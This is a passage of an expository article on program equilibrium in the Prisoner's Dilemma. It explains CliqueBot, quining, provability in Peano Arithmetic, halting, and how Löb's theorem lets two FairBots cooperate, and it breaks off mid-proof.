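# Proving What Halting Programs Do: Provability and Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma

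## The game, the programs and the formal system

In a program game, each player submits a computer program to play on their behalf. Each program receives the other's source code and returns an action, and the two actions determine the players' payoffs. Economists, computer scientists and logicians have studied such games since the 1980s, mostly through the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the standard analysis leads two rational players to an outcome that both like less than another available one. Access to source code changes the analysis because a program can make its cooperation depend on the opponent's text or behaviour. If a program halts, meaning that it finishes running and returns an output, a formal system of arithmetic can prove that it returns that output. Another program can search for this proof and act on it.

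### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two suspects sit in separate cells. Each can stay silent or confess, and whatever the other does, each gets off more lightly by confessing. Yet both get off more lightly if both stay silent than if both confess. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied this story, but Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation usually get credit for the game behind it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950.

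Game theorists write "cooperate" for staying silent and "defect" for confessing, and they replace prison terms with numbers, higher being better. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used these, with Row's payoff first in each pair:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row does better by one unit by defecting in both cases, so defection *strictly dominates* cooperation, and by symmetry the same holds for Column. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

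Howard lists two further arguments for defecting. The first is that defection guarantees a payoff of at least 1, while a cooperator may get 0. The second is that mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. He thinks the dominance argument is the most powerful. It also requires the fewest assumptions, because Row needs no view about whether Column is rational or what Column wants.

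All this concerns a game played once. If the same two people play repeatedly with no known last round, the threat of later defection can sustain cooperation. A single play has no later rounds, so any case for cooperating must rest on something other than that threat.

Anatol Rapoport offered an argument for cooperating in 1966. He argued that two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, just as two good students reach the same answer to a sum. The only possible outcomes are then both cooperating (2 each) and both defecting (1 each), and a rational player picks the first. Howard, who reports the argument, calls it unusual and adds that Rapoport did not press it hard. Douglas Hofstadter revived it in 1983 under the name "superrationality". A defender of dominance will object that Row is reasoning as if Row's choice settled Column's, when Column's choice does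 not depend on it. The argument also depends on the word "rational", which, as Howard points out, has no clear meaning in this game until someone defines it.

### Submitting programs instead of actions

Howard replaced rational people with computer programs. The assumption that "each player knows that the other is rational" becomes "each program receives the other's source code as input", which is much clearer.

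The first player submits a program p and the second submits a program q. A computer runs p on the source code of q to get the first player's action, p(q), and runs q on the source code of p to get the second player's action, q(p). The players then receive the payoffs in the table for that pair of actions. A *program equilibrium* is a pair (p, q) such that neither player can gain by changing only their own program. Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the term in *Program Equilibrium* and notes that a program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which the strategies are programs.

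The definition only works if every program returns an action. Tennenholtz used a small programming language without loops, in which every program trivially halts. For richer languages, he would require each program to reach an action whatever the other players submit. Howard limited the time or the number of steps. These restrictions matter because the first idea that occurs to most people is to have the program simulate its opponent and respond to what the opponent will do. If both programs are written that way, each simulates the other without end, and neither returns an action.

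Writing conditional strategies as programs makes them definite. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example in which Row resolves to do the same as Column, while Column resolves to do the opposite of Row. No pair of actions satisfies both resolutions. If each player instead resolves to copy the other, two pairs of actions satisfy both resolutions, and nothing determines which pair is played. With programs, the outcome is determined, because each program either returns an action or runs forever on a specified input.

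The two simplest programs ignore their input: CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. A pair of DefectBots is a program equilibrium, since a program playing against DefectBot gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium outcome in the program game, but the dominance argument for defecting no longer holds. That argument compares Row's two actions while Column's action stays fixed. In the program game, only Column's program stays fixed, and the action it returns may depend on what Row submits. DefectBot is the best program to submit against some programs and a poor choice against others.

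### CliqueBot

The simplest program that makes use of this is CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself:

```
CliqueBot(opponent_source):
    if opponent_source == my_source:
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the remaining CliqueBot defects. The player who switched then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Since switching always lowers a player's payoff, two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium, with mutual cooperation in a single play of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

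Howard illustrated the advantage with an imaginary tournament of ten programs, five that always defect and five self-recognising ones, in which each program plays every other once. A program that always defects scores 1 in each of its nine matches, for a total of 9. A self-recognising program scores 2 against each of the four others of its kind and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

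The pseudocode does not show how the variable `my_source` gets the program's own text. Tennenholtz's language has the comparison built in. He traces the idea to John von Neumann, who observed that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read. In an ordinary language the programmer has to supply the text, and pasting a copy of the program into itself cannot work because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end.

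The solution is called *quining*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The program begins with instructions along these lines: "Let T be the text stored at the end of this program. Build the string that consists of T followed by T in quotation marks. If the opponent's source equals that string, return Cooperate; otherwise return Defect." It ends with a copy of those instructions, and nothing else, in quotation marks. The whole program is therefore the instructions followed by the instructions in quotation marks, which is exactly the string it builds. The stored copy is shorter than the program, so there is no regress. Howard gave an English version of the trick and a working version in BASIC, which has eighteen lines of instructions, the same eighteen lines again as data, and a final END.

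The trick is general because Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that for any computable procedure F with two inputs, there is a program e that returns F(e, x) on input x, where the e passed to F is the program's own source code. If F returns Cooperate when its two inputs are equal and Defect otherwise, then e is CliqueBot. The same theorem justifies any pseudocode that mentions the program's own source.

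Several people devised this program independently. R. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 paper, which Howard discovered only as his own article was about to go to press. Howard credits the economist Ken Binmore with the idea of letting players inspect each other's descriptions. Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, was dissatisfied with the foundations of game theory, which by his count had at least ten serious rival notions of equilibrium. He proposed treating players as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, that exchange their code numbers before play. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) reports that Binmore's own analysis rejects cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational, and that he objected to theories in which a player can cope only with opponents who reason as that player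 does. He thought a rational player should also be able to exploit bad play. CliqueBot does exploit the most obvious bad play, since it defects against CooperateBot and takes 3, but Binmore's complaint applies to its dealings with everybody else. Tennenholtz reproduced the program in 2004, supplied the general definition of equilibrium, and characterised the payoffs that program equilibria can reach in any game.

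### The trouble with exact copies

CliqueBot solves the dilemma only for players who have already agreed on its exact text. If two players submit CliqueBot but one adds a comment, which the computer ignores when running the program, the texts differ, so both programs defect and each player gets 1 instead of 2. Howard noticed that a few extra spaces in one line of his BASIC program (with the matching change to the stored data) are enough to cause this. Two CliqueBots written in different programming languages also defect against each other. A mismatched pair isn't even an equilibrium, since either player would have got 2 by submitting the other's version, but the players find out about the mismatch too late to switch.

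Howard saw a real problem in how to cooperate with a wider range of opponents without being exploited by those outside the group. He suggested, among other things, comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that programs could differ in everything else. Another fix is a list of acceptable program texts. Barasz and colleagues find the list brittle too, because somebody has to decide in advance, outside the program, which texts belong on it.

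It would be better to ask whether the opponent *behaves* the same way, however it is written. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge consider this in *Program equilibrium* (2011) and point out that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. But a player doesn't need to know whether two programs agree on every possible input. It only needs to know what its opponent does in this match, which is one output on one input. A program can search for a proof about that output. FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues build on this idea, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it.

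### Peano Arithmetic and the box

A *formal system* is a fixed set of axioms and inference rules, precise enough for a computer to check any alleged proof. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. The last formula is the statement proved. Because proofs are finite strings of symbols, a program can search for them by generating every string in order of length and checking each one.

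The standard system for the natural numbers is *Peano Arithmetic*, or PA. Its axioms govern zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include induction: if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n has it, then every number has it.

To express claims about programs in PA, we can code programs as numbers, using a method devised by the logician Kurt Gödel. A fixed rule turns a source file, which is a string of symbols, into a single number called its *Gödel number*. (A file on a disk is already one long binary number, more or less.) Running a program then amounts to a computation on numbers, and PA can express any such computation, so "the program with number p, run on the number q, halts and returns Cooperate" abbreviates an extremely long sentence of pure arithmetic. Barasz and colleagues simplify this by using formulas instead of programs.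 They treat an agent as a formula with one gap, which is filled with the opponent's Gödel number. The agent cooperates if the resulting sentence is true and defects if it is false.

Proofs are also strings, so they have Gödel numbers, and checking a proof is a computation. The statement "some number codes a proof of P in PA" is therefore a sentence of arithmetic, so PA can prove things about what PA proves. Logicians write this statement as □P and read it as "box P" or "P is provable".

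A formal system is *sound* if it proves only true statements, and *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For PA, consistency is equivalent to never proving 0 = 1. If we write ⊥ for 0 = 1, the sentence ¬□⊥ ("there is no proof of 0 = 1") expresses PA's consistency in PA's own language. A sound system must be consistent, because 0 = 1 is false. Soundness is the property that matters for a program that cooperates based on a proof, because an unsound system might prove that a defector cooperates.

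Gödel's *second incompleteness theorem* implies that if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove ¬□⊥. The same holds for every consistent formal system that extends PA, each with respect to its own consistency. Hardly any mathematician doubts that PA is consistent, but the grounds for that confidence go beyond what PA can prove. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on, but no system in the series can prove its own consistency. Adding the opposite axiom, □⊥, to PA shows that a consistent system can be unsound. If PA is consistent, the new system is too, because PA cannot refute □⊥, but □⊥ is false.

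Three claims about a statement P are easy to confuse: that P is true, that P is provable, and that it is provable that P is provable. For example, P could be "DefectBot defects against CliqueBot".

- P is true. Run DefectBot on CliqueBot's source code and it returns Defect.
- P is provable. PA contains a finite proof of P, which follows DefectBot's one-step run. In other words, □P is true.
- It is provable that P is provable. PA contains a further proof, whose last line is □P. It takes the number that codes the first proof and verifies, by arithmetic, that it does code a proof of P.

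All three hold for DefectBot, which is partly why people confuse them. But not all three hold for a statement that Barasz and colleagues single out, "PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates." This statement is true if PA is consistent, because PA proves that DefectBot defects, and a proof that it cooperates would give PA a contradiction. That argument relies on the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove. PA therefore cannot prove the statement, but PA+1, which has the consistency of PA as an axiom, can.

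The same gap affects the step from "P is provable" back to "P". Anyone who takes PA to be sound accepts this step, but it is not always available inside PA. For example, let P be 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, the sentence "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that 0 = 1 is not provable. This is again the consistency of PA, which PA does not prove.

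## What a formal system can prove about a program that halts

### From a run to a proof

A run that halts takes finitely many steps, so we can write down a complete record of the memory contents at the start and after each step, ending with the output. The statement "program p on input x halts with output y" means that such a record exists. If it exists, PA can prove the statement. The proof consists of the record and a check that each entry follows from the one before by the rules of the programming language.

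Take a small program that ignores its opponent:

```
CountdownBot(opponent_source):
    n = 2
    while n > 0:
        n = n - 1
    return Cooperate
```

We can record CountdownBot's run by listing the value of n each time the computer reaches the loop test, which gives 2, 1, 0. "CountdownBot cooperates" then means that there is a finite list that starts with 2, ends with 0, and goes down by one at each step.

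PA's statements are only about numbers, so the list needs a code number. One scheme uses the entries as exponents of successive primes, after adding 1 to each so that a zero entry still leaves its prime in the product. The list 2, 1, 0 becomes 2³ × 3² × 5¹ = 360. The claim is now "some number codes a list with these properties", and 360 is such a number. The proof factorises 360, subtracts the added 1s to recover the list, and confirms that 2 = 1 + 1 and 1 = 0 + 1.

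Logicians call a claim of this form a *Σ₁ sentence* (read "sigma-one"). It begins with "there is a number such that", and a finite calculation can check whether any particular number fits the rest. PA proves every true Σ₁ sentence, a property called *Σ₁-completeness*. The argument is the same as for CountdownBot. Take a number that makes the sentence true and carry out the calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes that even Robinson arithmetic, which has seven axioms and no induction, is strong enough to prove them all.

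PA also rules out the wrong outputs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the standard form of this fact: for every computable function f and every input x, PA proves that a number y is the output if and only if y equals f(x). So if a program halts and defects, PA proves that it defects and that it does not cooperate.

Conversely, if PA is sound, a program returns whatever PA proves it returns. Soundness for Σ₁ sentences is enough, and against an opponent that halts, consistency is enough. If the opponent halts and defects, PA proves that it does not cooperate, so PA would be inconsistent if it also proved that the opponent cooperates.

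A consistent system can prove false statements about what an opponent does if the opponent never halts. Consider a program that searches for a PA proof of 0 = 1 and cooperates if it finds one. If PA is consistent, this program never halts. Adding the false axiom □⊥ to PA gives a system that is also consistent, but it proves that the program halts and cooperates, because □⊥ means that such a proof exists.

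### Proofs that are shorter than runs

Now change the 2 in CountdownBot to a trillion. The record has a trillion and one entries, and a computer that goes through the loop a billion times a second needs about 17 minutes to finish. A proof that checked every entry would be longer still, but induction gives a much shorter one:

- If the computer reaches the loop test with n = 0, the program cooperates.
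- Suppose the program cooperates whenever the computer reaches the test with n = k. If the computer reaches the test with n = k + 1, one pass through the loop brings it back with n = k, so the program cooperates in that case too.
- Therefore the program cooperates from every starting value, including a trillion.

These lines become much longer when written out in PA, because the formal text must define what it means for the computer to reach the loop test. When the loop runs for longer, only the starting number in that text gets longer.

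The length of a proof depends on the notation for numbers. PA traditionally writes 5 as SSSSS0, with one S for each unit, so a trillion written this way takes more symbols than the run has steps. Critch therefore has his formal system write numbers in binary, where a trillion takes 40 digits. With a starting value of 10¹⁰⁰, the program would run for far longer than the age of the universe on any computer, but the number would have only 333 binary digits. Critch also lets a proof define abbreviations, so a long number has to appear in full only once. He measures proofs in characters rather than lines, because even a three-line proof could be too long for any physical computer to store.

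Formal proofs of simple facts are long by everyday standards. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, consider a proof that DefectBot defects. Ten characters are too few for this proof, but they expect a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, to be more than enough in any reasonable proof language. They think a hardworking undergraduate could write it out by hand. One proof covers every opponent because DefectBot ignores its input.

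So a program that searches for proofs can sometimes prove what a slow opponent will do without running it. The countdown has a short proof because every pass through the loop is like the last. But if a program's steps follow no such pattern, the shortest proof of its output may be about as long as its run.

### Searches that succeed and searches that fail

Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and cooperate as soon as it finds an exception. If there is an exception, the program halts and PA proves that it cooperates. If there is none, the program runs forever, but no finite record of its run shows this, because the next number tested could still be an exception.

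If a search succeeds, PA can prove that it does, because PA proves every true Σ₁ claim. The claim that an unlimited search fails is about every number. PA can prove some claims of this kind with a general argument, for instance that a search for an even number that is also odd will never succeed. But others are true and have no proof in PA.

A proof that PA can neither prove nor refute Goldbach's conjecture would also show that the conjecture is true. If it were false, there would be a counterexample, and PA could refute the conjecture by checking that counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same reasoning to explain why people call Gödel's undecidable sentence "true but unprovable".

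The most important searches here are searches for proofs. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, so if P is provable, PA proves □P. But if P is not provable, PA never proves ¬□P. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so if some statement has no proof, the system is consistent. PA can carry out this argument, so a PA proof of ¬□P would give a PA proof that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

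PA can prove that a search for a PA proof succeeds, but never that such a search fails. PA+1 can prove that some searches for PA proofs fail, but it cannot prove that any search for a PA+1 proof fails.

### FairBot against DefectBot

FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Against DefectBot, its action depends on whether PA is consistent:

1. PA proves that DefectBot defects against FairBot, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. Conversely, an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. So "PA proves that DefectBot cooperates with FairBot" is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent".
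2. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly when PA has the proof described in step 1. So "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is equivalent to "PA is consistent".

If we write FB and DB for the two programs, and C and D for the two actions, PA proves this chain of equivalences:

FB(DB) = D ↔ ¬□[DB(FB) = C] ↔ ¬□⊥

Since PA is consistent, FairBot defects against DefectBot, and both players get 1. But PA cannot prove that FairBot defects, because this would amount to proving its own consistency. It also cannot prove that FairBot cooperates, since that is false and PA is sound. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it proves that FairBot defects. Barasz and colleagues call the difference between PA and PA+1 on this point essential. Any program that needs a proof of how FairBot treats DefectBot has to search in PA+1 or something stronger.

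People easily confuse an argument about a program with an argument that the program could find. This happened in the discussion of *AI cooperation in practice*, a 2010 post by the programmer Vladimir Slepnev. His program A checks every proof up to an enormous fixed length, looking for a proof that A and its opponent return the same value. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. One reader objected that A must get stuck against an opponent that always defects. The reader argued that if A defects too, both return the same value, so A should find a proof of this and cooperate, and then the values differ.

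Slepnev replied that A cannot get stuck, because it has only finitely many proofs to check. It defects, because it could cooperate only after accepting a proof of something false. This argument assumes that A's proof checker is correct. An outside observer may assume this, but A's own formal system cannot prove it, so A cannot use the argument. Because A halts, Σ₁-completeness guarantees that there is a proof that A defects. That proof must be so long that using it to prove the values match would exceed A's limit, since otherwise A would have cooperated.

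### Opponents that never halt

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts. His argument adapts easily to a program game. Suppose HaltCheck(p, q) always correctly reports whether program p halts when it receives the source code q. Then a player could submit this:

```
ContraryBot(opponent_source):
    if HaltCheck(opponent_source, opponent_source) == "halts":
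        loop forever
    else:
        return Cooperate
```

Suppose ContraryBot plays a copy of itself. If HaltCheck reports that ContraryBot halts on its own source code, ContraryBot loops forever. If HaltCheck reports that ContraryBot does not halt, ContraryBot returns Cooperate immediately. The report is wrong in both cases, so HaltCheck cannot exist.

Predicting whether an arbitrary program will cooperate is at least as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program halts. For any program M, a player can submit a program that runs M and then cooperates. This program cooperates if and only if M halts, so a program that correctly predicted every opponent could also decide whether any given program halts.

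Every sound formal system at least as strong as PA shares PA's difficulty with failed searches. If such a system could prove every true statement of the form "p never halts on x", we could run two searches side by side, one for a proof that p halts on x and one for a proof that it never does. One of them would always succeed, so we could decide halting, which no program can do. So for every such system, there are some true statements of this form that it can't prove, and adding axioms only changes which ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the abstract essence of the first incompleteness theorem as the existence of sets whose members a machine can list, but for which no machine can decide what belongs.

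Non-halting also arises between programs that look harmless. Consider MirrorBot, which simulates its opponent and copies the result:

```
MirrorBot(opponent_source):
    return run(opponent_source, my_source)
```

MirrorBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, but two MirrorBots playing each other never halt. Suppose the first halted after t steps. Its run would contain a complete run of the second, which would therefore take fewer than t steps. That run would in turn contain a complete run of the first, which would take fewer steps still. But this innermost run is the same computation as the first, so it takes t steps, which is a contradiction. The argument applies to any two programs that each run the other to the end before returning an action. PA can carry out the argument too, so in this case PA does prove that the programs never halt.

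Simulation can avoid this regress if the programs sometimes stop at random and cooperate. The advantage of proof search is that a proof about a run does not have to include every step of the run, as the countdown shows. Two proof-searching programs do not fall into the same regress, although showing why takes a further theorem. Critch and colleagues find that most people expect them to, and compare the expected regress to a stack overflow, the crash that occurs when a program calls itself too many times.

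A program game has to specify payoffs for every pair of entries, so it needs a way to handle programs that might not halt. Tennenholtz's loop-free language excludes them, but it also excludes many programs that do halt. Howard's time limit allows any language but cuts off slow programs. A one-minute limit stops the trillion-step CountdownBot before it can cooperate, even though a short proof shows that it would have. A player in a game with a time limit needs proofs about what the opponent does within that limit.

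The rules could instead assign a default action, for example by counting every program that never halts as a defector. This rule is mathematically well defined, but no referee can apply it in every case without deciding the halting problem. Under it, "the opponent cooperates" is still a Σ₁ claim, which PA proves whenever it is true, but "the opponent defects" now means that the opponent either halts with Defect or never halts, and this can be true without being provable in PA.

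Critch and colleagues write both the search limit and the default action into the program. Its search function goes through all strings up to a chosen length in alphabetical order and passes each one to a proof checker. If none is a valid proof, the function returns False and the program takes the default action. Every program of this kind halts because the search is finite.

### The "else" branch and the halting oracle

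FairBot has no length limit in its original form:

```
FairBot(opponent_source):
    if PA proves "opponent cooperates with FairBot":
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

An ordinary computer can only test the condition in this code by checking one possible proof after another. If a proof exists, the computer eventually finds it and returns Cooperate; otherwise it searches forever and never reaches the `else` branch, as would happen when FairBot plays against DefectBot.

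Critch therefore calls such agents non-computable logical entities. Barasz and colleagues avoid the difficulty by defining agents as formulas, because a sentence of arithmetic is true or false even if no computation can determine which. This definition also allows formulas that no system in the series PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on can prove or disprove. They mention such formulas but work with agents that do not have this problem.

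Another way to make sense of the code is to add a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that determines in one step whether any given ordinary program halts. FairBot can then check whether PA proves a statement P by asking the oracle about a program that searches all possible proofs and halts if it finds one of P. If that program halts, FairBot cooperates. Otherwise, it takes the `else` branch and defects. With the oracle, FairBot halts against every opponent.

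Σ₁-completeness applies only to ordinary programs, whose records a finite calculation can check. It does not cover FairBot with an oracle, which halts against DefectBot and returns Defect even though PA cannot prove that it does. The record of that run contains the entry "the oracle answered no", and to check this entry PA would have to prove that a proof search never succeeds. PA can confirm a "yes" by checking the proof that the search finds, so whenever FairBot cooperates, PA can prove that it does.

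PA can still express what programs with an oracle do, as Benja Fallenstein's *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) explains. The language of PA contains a formula that is true exactly when a given oracle program halts with a given output. From the program's source code, PA can then prove statements of the form "the program returns this action if and only if that sentence is provable". For FairBot, the statement is "FairBot cooperates with X if and only if □[X cooperates with FairBot]", which is used in the match against DefectBot.

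### Slepnev's agent

Slepnev used an oracle for a different purpose in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), based on an idea he developed with Vladimir Nesov. UDT stands for *updateless decision theory*, a family of proposals for analyzing an agent as a program by what follows from each output it could return. Slepnev's main example is Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts 1,000 in one box, and puts 1,000,000 in a second box only if it predicts that the agent will leave the first box behind. Slepnev writes this as a program U, which runs the agent A once to fill the boxes and once to determine what A takes. A returns 1 to take only the second box and 2 to take both.

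A has access to the source code of both programs. It uses the oracle only to find out what some formal system S, such as PA, can prove:

1. If S proves that A does not return some action, return that action immediately.
2. For each action a, find a payoff u such that S proves "if A returns a, then U returns u". If there is no such payoff for some action, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

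The reason for step 1, which Slepnev calls "playing chicken with the universe", is Σ₁-completeness. Suppose A were an ordinary program that halts and returns 2. PA would prove this, and would therefore prove that A does not return 1. PA would then also prove "if A returns 1, then U returns 0", because an "if ... then" statement with a false first half is true. A program that found this proof first could take both boxes because of it, and the proof would depend only on the fact that the program takes both boxes. Slepnev calls such statements "silly" counterfactuals. An earlier version of his agent had a limit on proof length, but he disliked having to choose an arbitrary number unrelated to the problem.

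With step 1 in place, A takes only the second box. From the source code of U, S can prove that A gets 1,000,000 by returning 1 and 1,000 by returning 2. Suppose S also proved a different payoff for returning 1, say 42. Because the two payoffs contradict each other, S would prove that A does not return 1. Step 1 would then make A return an action that S had proved it does not return, which is impossible because S is sound. Step 3 therefore compares only the correct payoffs, and A returns 1.

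This argument relies on the soundness of S, so S itself cannot carry it out. If S is sound, it cannot prove which action A returns. Such a proof would imply that A does not return the other action, and step 1 would make that statement false. FairBot needs the oracle to reach its `else` branch. Slepnev's agent also uses the oracle to keep its own action unprovable in S, so that S can assign sensible consequences to the action A does not take.

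One objection in the comments was that a halting oracle only determines whether ordinary programs halt, while A and U both call the oracle. Slepnev replied that A uses the oracle only to check whether a search through the proofs of S halts, and that this search is an ordinary program even when the proofs are about programs that call the oracle. S needs some assumptions about the oracle, but they can be weak. Slepnev thought it might be enough for S to include the assumption that the oracle always returns the same output for the same input.

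The result carries over to the Prisoner's Dilemma if both players run A. The two copies return the same action, so S proves that each player gets 2 if A cooperates and 1 if A defects, and A therefore cooperates. Slepnev claimed this only for the symmetric case. When a reader asked about an opponent that cooperates only if it can prove that both programs will make the same move, Slepnev posted an eight-step argument that A would give up and the opponent would defect. He withdrew the argument after the reader found a mistake in it.

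## Writing a program that cooperates when it finds a proof

### FairBot

Before FairBot can look for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, it has to write down the sentence to be proved, which mentions both programs:

```
FairBot(opponent_source):
    target = "the program " + opponent_source +
             ", run on " + my_source + ", returns Cooperate"
    if PA proves target:
        return Cooperate
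    else:
        return Defect
```

Like CliqueBot, FairBot gets its own source code by quining. CliqueBot compares its code with the opponent's, while FairBot uses its code only to describe the opponent's input in the sentence it tries to prove. In the formal version of that sentence, both programs' source codes appear as Gödel numbers.

If FB stands for FairBot and X for any opponent, the program comes down to one formula:

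[FB(X) = C] ↔ □[X(FB) = C]

PA proves this equivalence for every X, since it follows from FairBot's source code. The results below need no other fact about the code.

A program is *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, meaning that PA proves only true statements. If FairBot cooperates with any opponent X, then PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, so X does cooperate. The usual reason for thinking that PA is sound is that its axioms are true of the natural numbers and its rules of inference never lead from true statements to a false one. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) give the same argument for DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a FairBot with a limited search. They also checked the argument in Lean, a language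 in which a computer verifies every step of a mathematical proof.

So FairBot never gets 0. It also never gets 3 against an ordinary program that halts, because if such an opponent cooperates, PA proves that it does and FairBot cooperates too. Against these opponents, both players get 2 or both get 1.

### Who goes first?

If both players submit FairBot, both programs cooperate. This is easy to get wrong, because each FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof that the other does. A natural argument is that neither can move first, so both searches fail, both programs defect, and each player gets 1. Critch discusses this argument and reports, informally, that everyone he asked about the match got it wrong at first. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, finds the correct answer deeply surprising, because the circular dependence seems to leave no way to start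 a proof.

The argument wrongly assumes that a program has to run before there can be a proof that it cooperates. Whether such a proof exists does not depend on whether the program has run or on who searches first. A proof that FairBot cooperates has to establish that there is a proof for FairBot to find, but it doesn't have to contain that proof.

This removes the reason to expect defection but doesn't yet give a reason to expect cooperation. Let P be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". When FairBot plays itself, the formula becomes P ↔ □P, which holds if P is either true and provable or false and unprovable. Barasz and colleagues write that both outcomes seem philosophically consistent.

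Logicians studied sentences like P long before anyone wrote FairBot. Gödel's undecidable sentence is equivalent to its own *un*provability. In 1952, Leon Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that PA proves every such sentence.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem is more general than Henkin's question. For any sentence P:

**If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.**

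Löb's theorem requires PA to *prove* the implication □P → P, which it does only for sentences P that it also proves. Critch illustrates the theorem with the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the primes. Even a PA proof that the hypothesis holds *if PA can prove it* would guarantee a PA proof of the hypothesis itself. If P is 0 = 1, then □P → P expresses the consistency of PA, so, as Levine points out, Löb's theorem includes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem as a special case.

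The proof uses three rules for the box:

- *Necessitation.* If PA proves P, then PA proves □P, because it can check the proof.
- *Distributivity.* PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). If we have a proof of "if P, then Q" and a proof of P, we can put one after the other and add Q as the last line. PA can verify that this always works.
- *Internal necessitation.* PA proves □P → □□P. The argument for necessitation is itself a piece of mathematics that PA can carry out.

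Necessitation applies only once PA has proved P. It is not the claim P → □P, which is false for any sentence that is true but unprovable.

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. The *diagonal lemma* provides one, much as quining lets a program refer to its own source code. For any property that PA can express, there is a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to the claim that ψ's Gödel number has that property. If we choose the property "if the sentence with this number is provable, then P", ψ amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then P".

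Now assume that PA proves □P → P. Then PA proves each of these lines:

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → P), by the diagonal lemma.
2. ψ → (□ψ → P), which is one half of line 1.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → P)), by necessitation from line 2.
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → P), by distributivity from line 3.
5. □(□ψ → P) → (□□ψ → □P), by distributivity.
6. □ψ → (□□ψ → □P), from lines 4 and 5.
7. □ψ → □□ψ, by internal necessitation.
8. □ψ → □P, from lines 6 and 7.
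9. □P → P, by assumption.
10. □ψ → P, from lines 8 and 9.
11. ψ, because line 10 is the right-hand side of line 1.
12. □ψ, by necessitation from line 11.
13. P, from lines 10 and 12.

Lines 1 to 8 hold for any P and show that if ψ is provable, then P is provable. Only line 9 uses the assumption, to conclude that if ψ is provable, then P is true. That is what ψ means, so PA has proved ψ, and P follows.

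Deriving P from a sentence that mentions only itself and P looks suspicious. If we replace "provable" with "true", ψ becomes Curry's paradox, "if this sentence is true, then P", which seems to prove any P. PA avoids the paradox because no formula of arithmetic expresses truth for all sentences of arithmetic. PA can express provability, but the argument using provability needs line 9, which PA doesn't prove for most sentences.

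Critch and colleagues suspect that ψ is unnecessary. They conjecture that one could instead construct a whole proof that refers to itself, along the lines of "This proof is a proof of P; so P is provable; by assumption, P follows". They list whether this can be done as an open problem.

### Applying it to FairBot

Let P again be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If PA has a proof of P, then FairBot's search succeeds and FairBot cooperates, so P is true. PA can prove this implication, □P → P, from FairBot's source code. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves P. Each FairBot's search then finds a proof, so both cooperate and each player gets 2.

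Neither FairBot needs an oracle in this match, because the proof exists and an ordinary search will find it. FairBots with a large enough search limit also cooperate with each other, by a bounded version of Löb's theorem.

So far the two programs have had the same text, as two CliqueBots must. Barasz and colleagues call this "a tidy logical accident" and give a second proof that does not use it. Let FB₁ and FB₂ be two FairBots by different programmers, and let

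- A be "FB₁ cooperates with FB₂",
- B be "FB₂ cooperates with FB₁".

FB₂ cooperates if it finds a proof of A, and FB₁ cooperates if it finds a proof of B. PA can therefore prove □A → B and □B → A, which make a circle. Löb's theorem resolves it if we apply it to A and B together:

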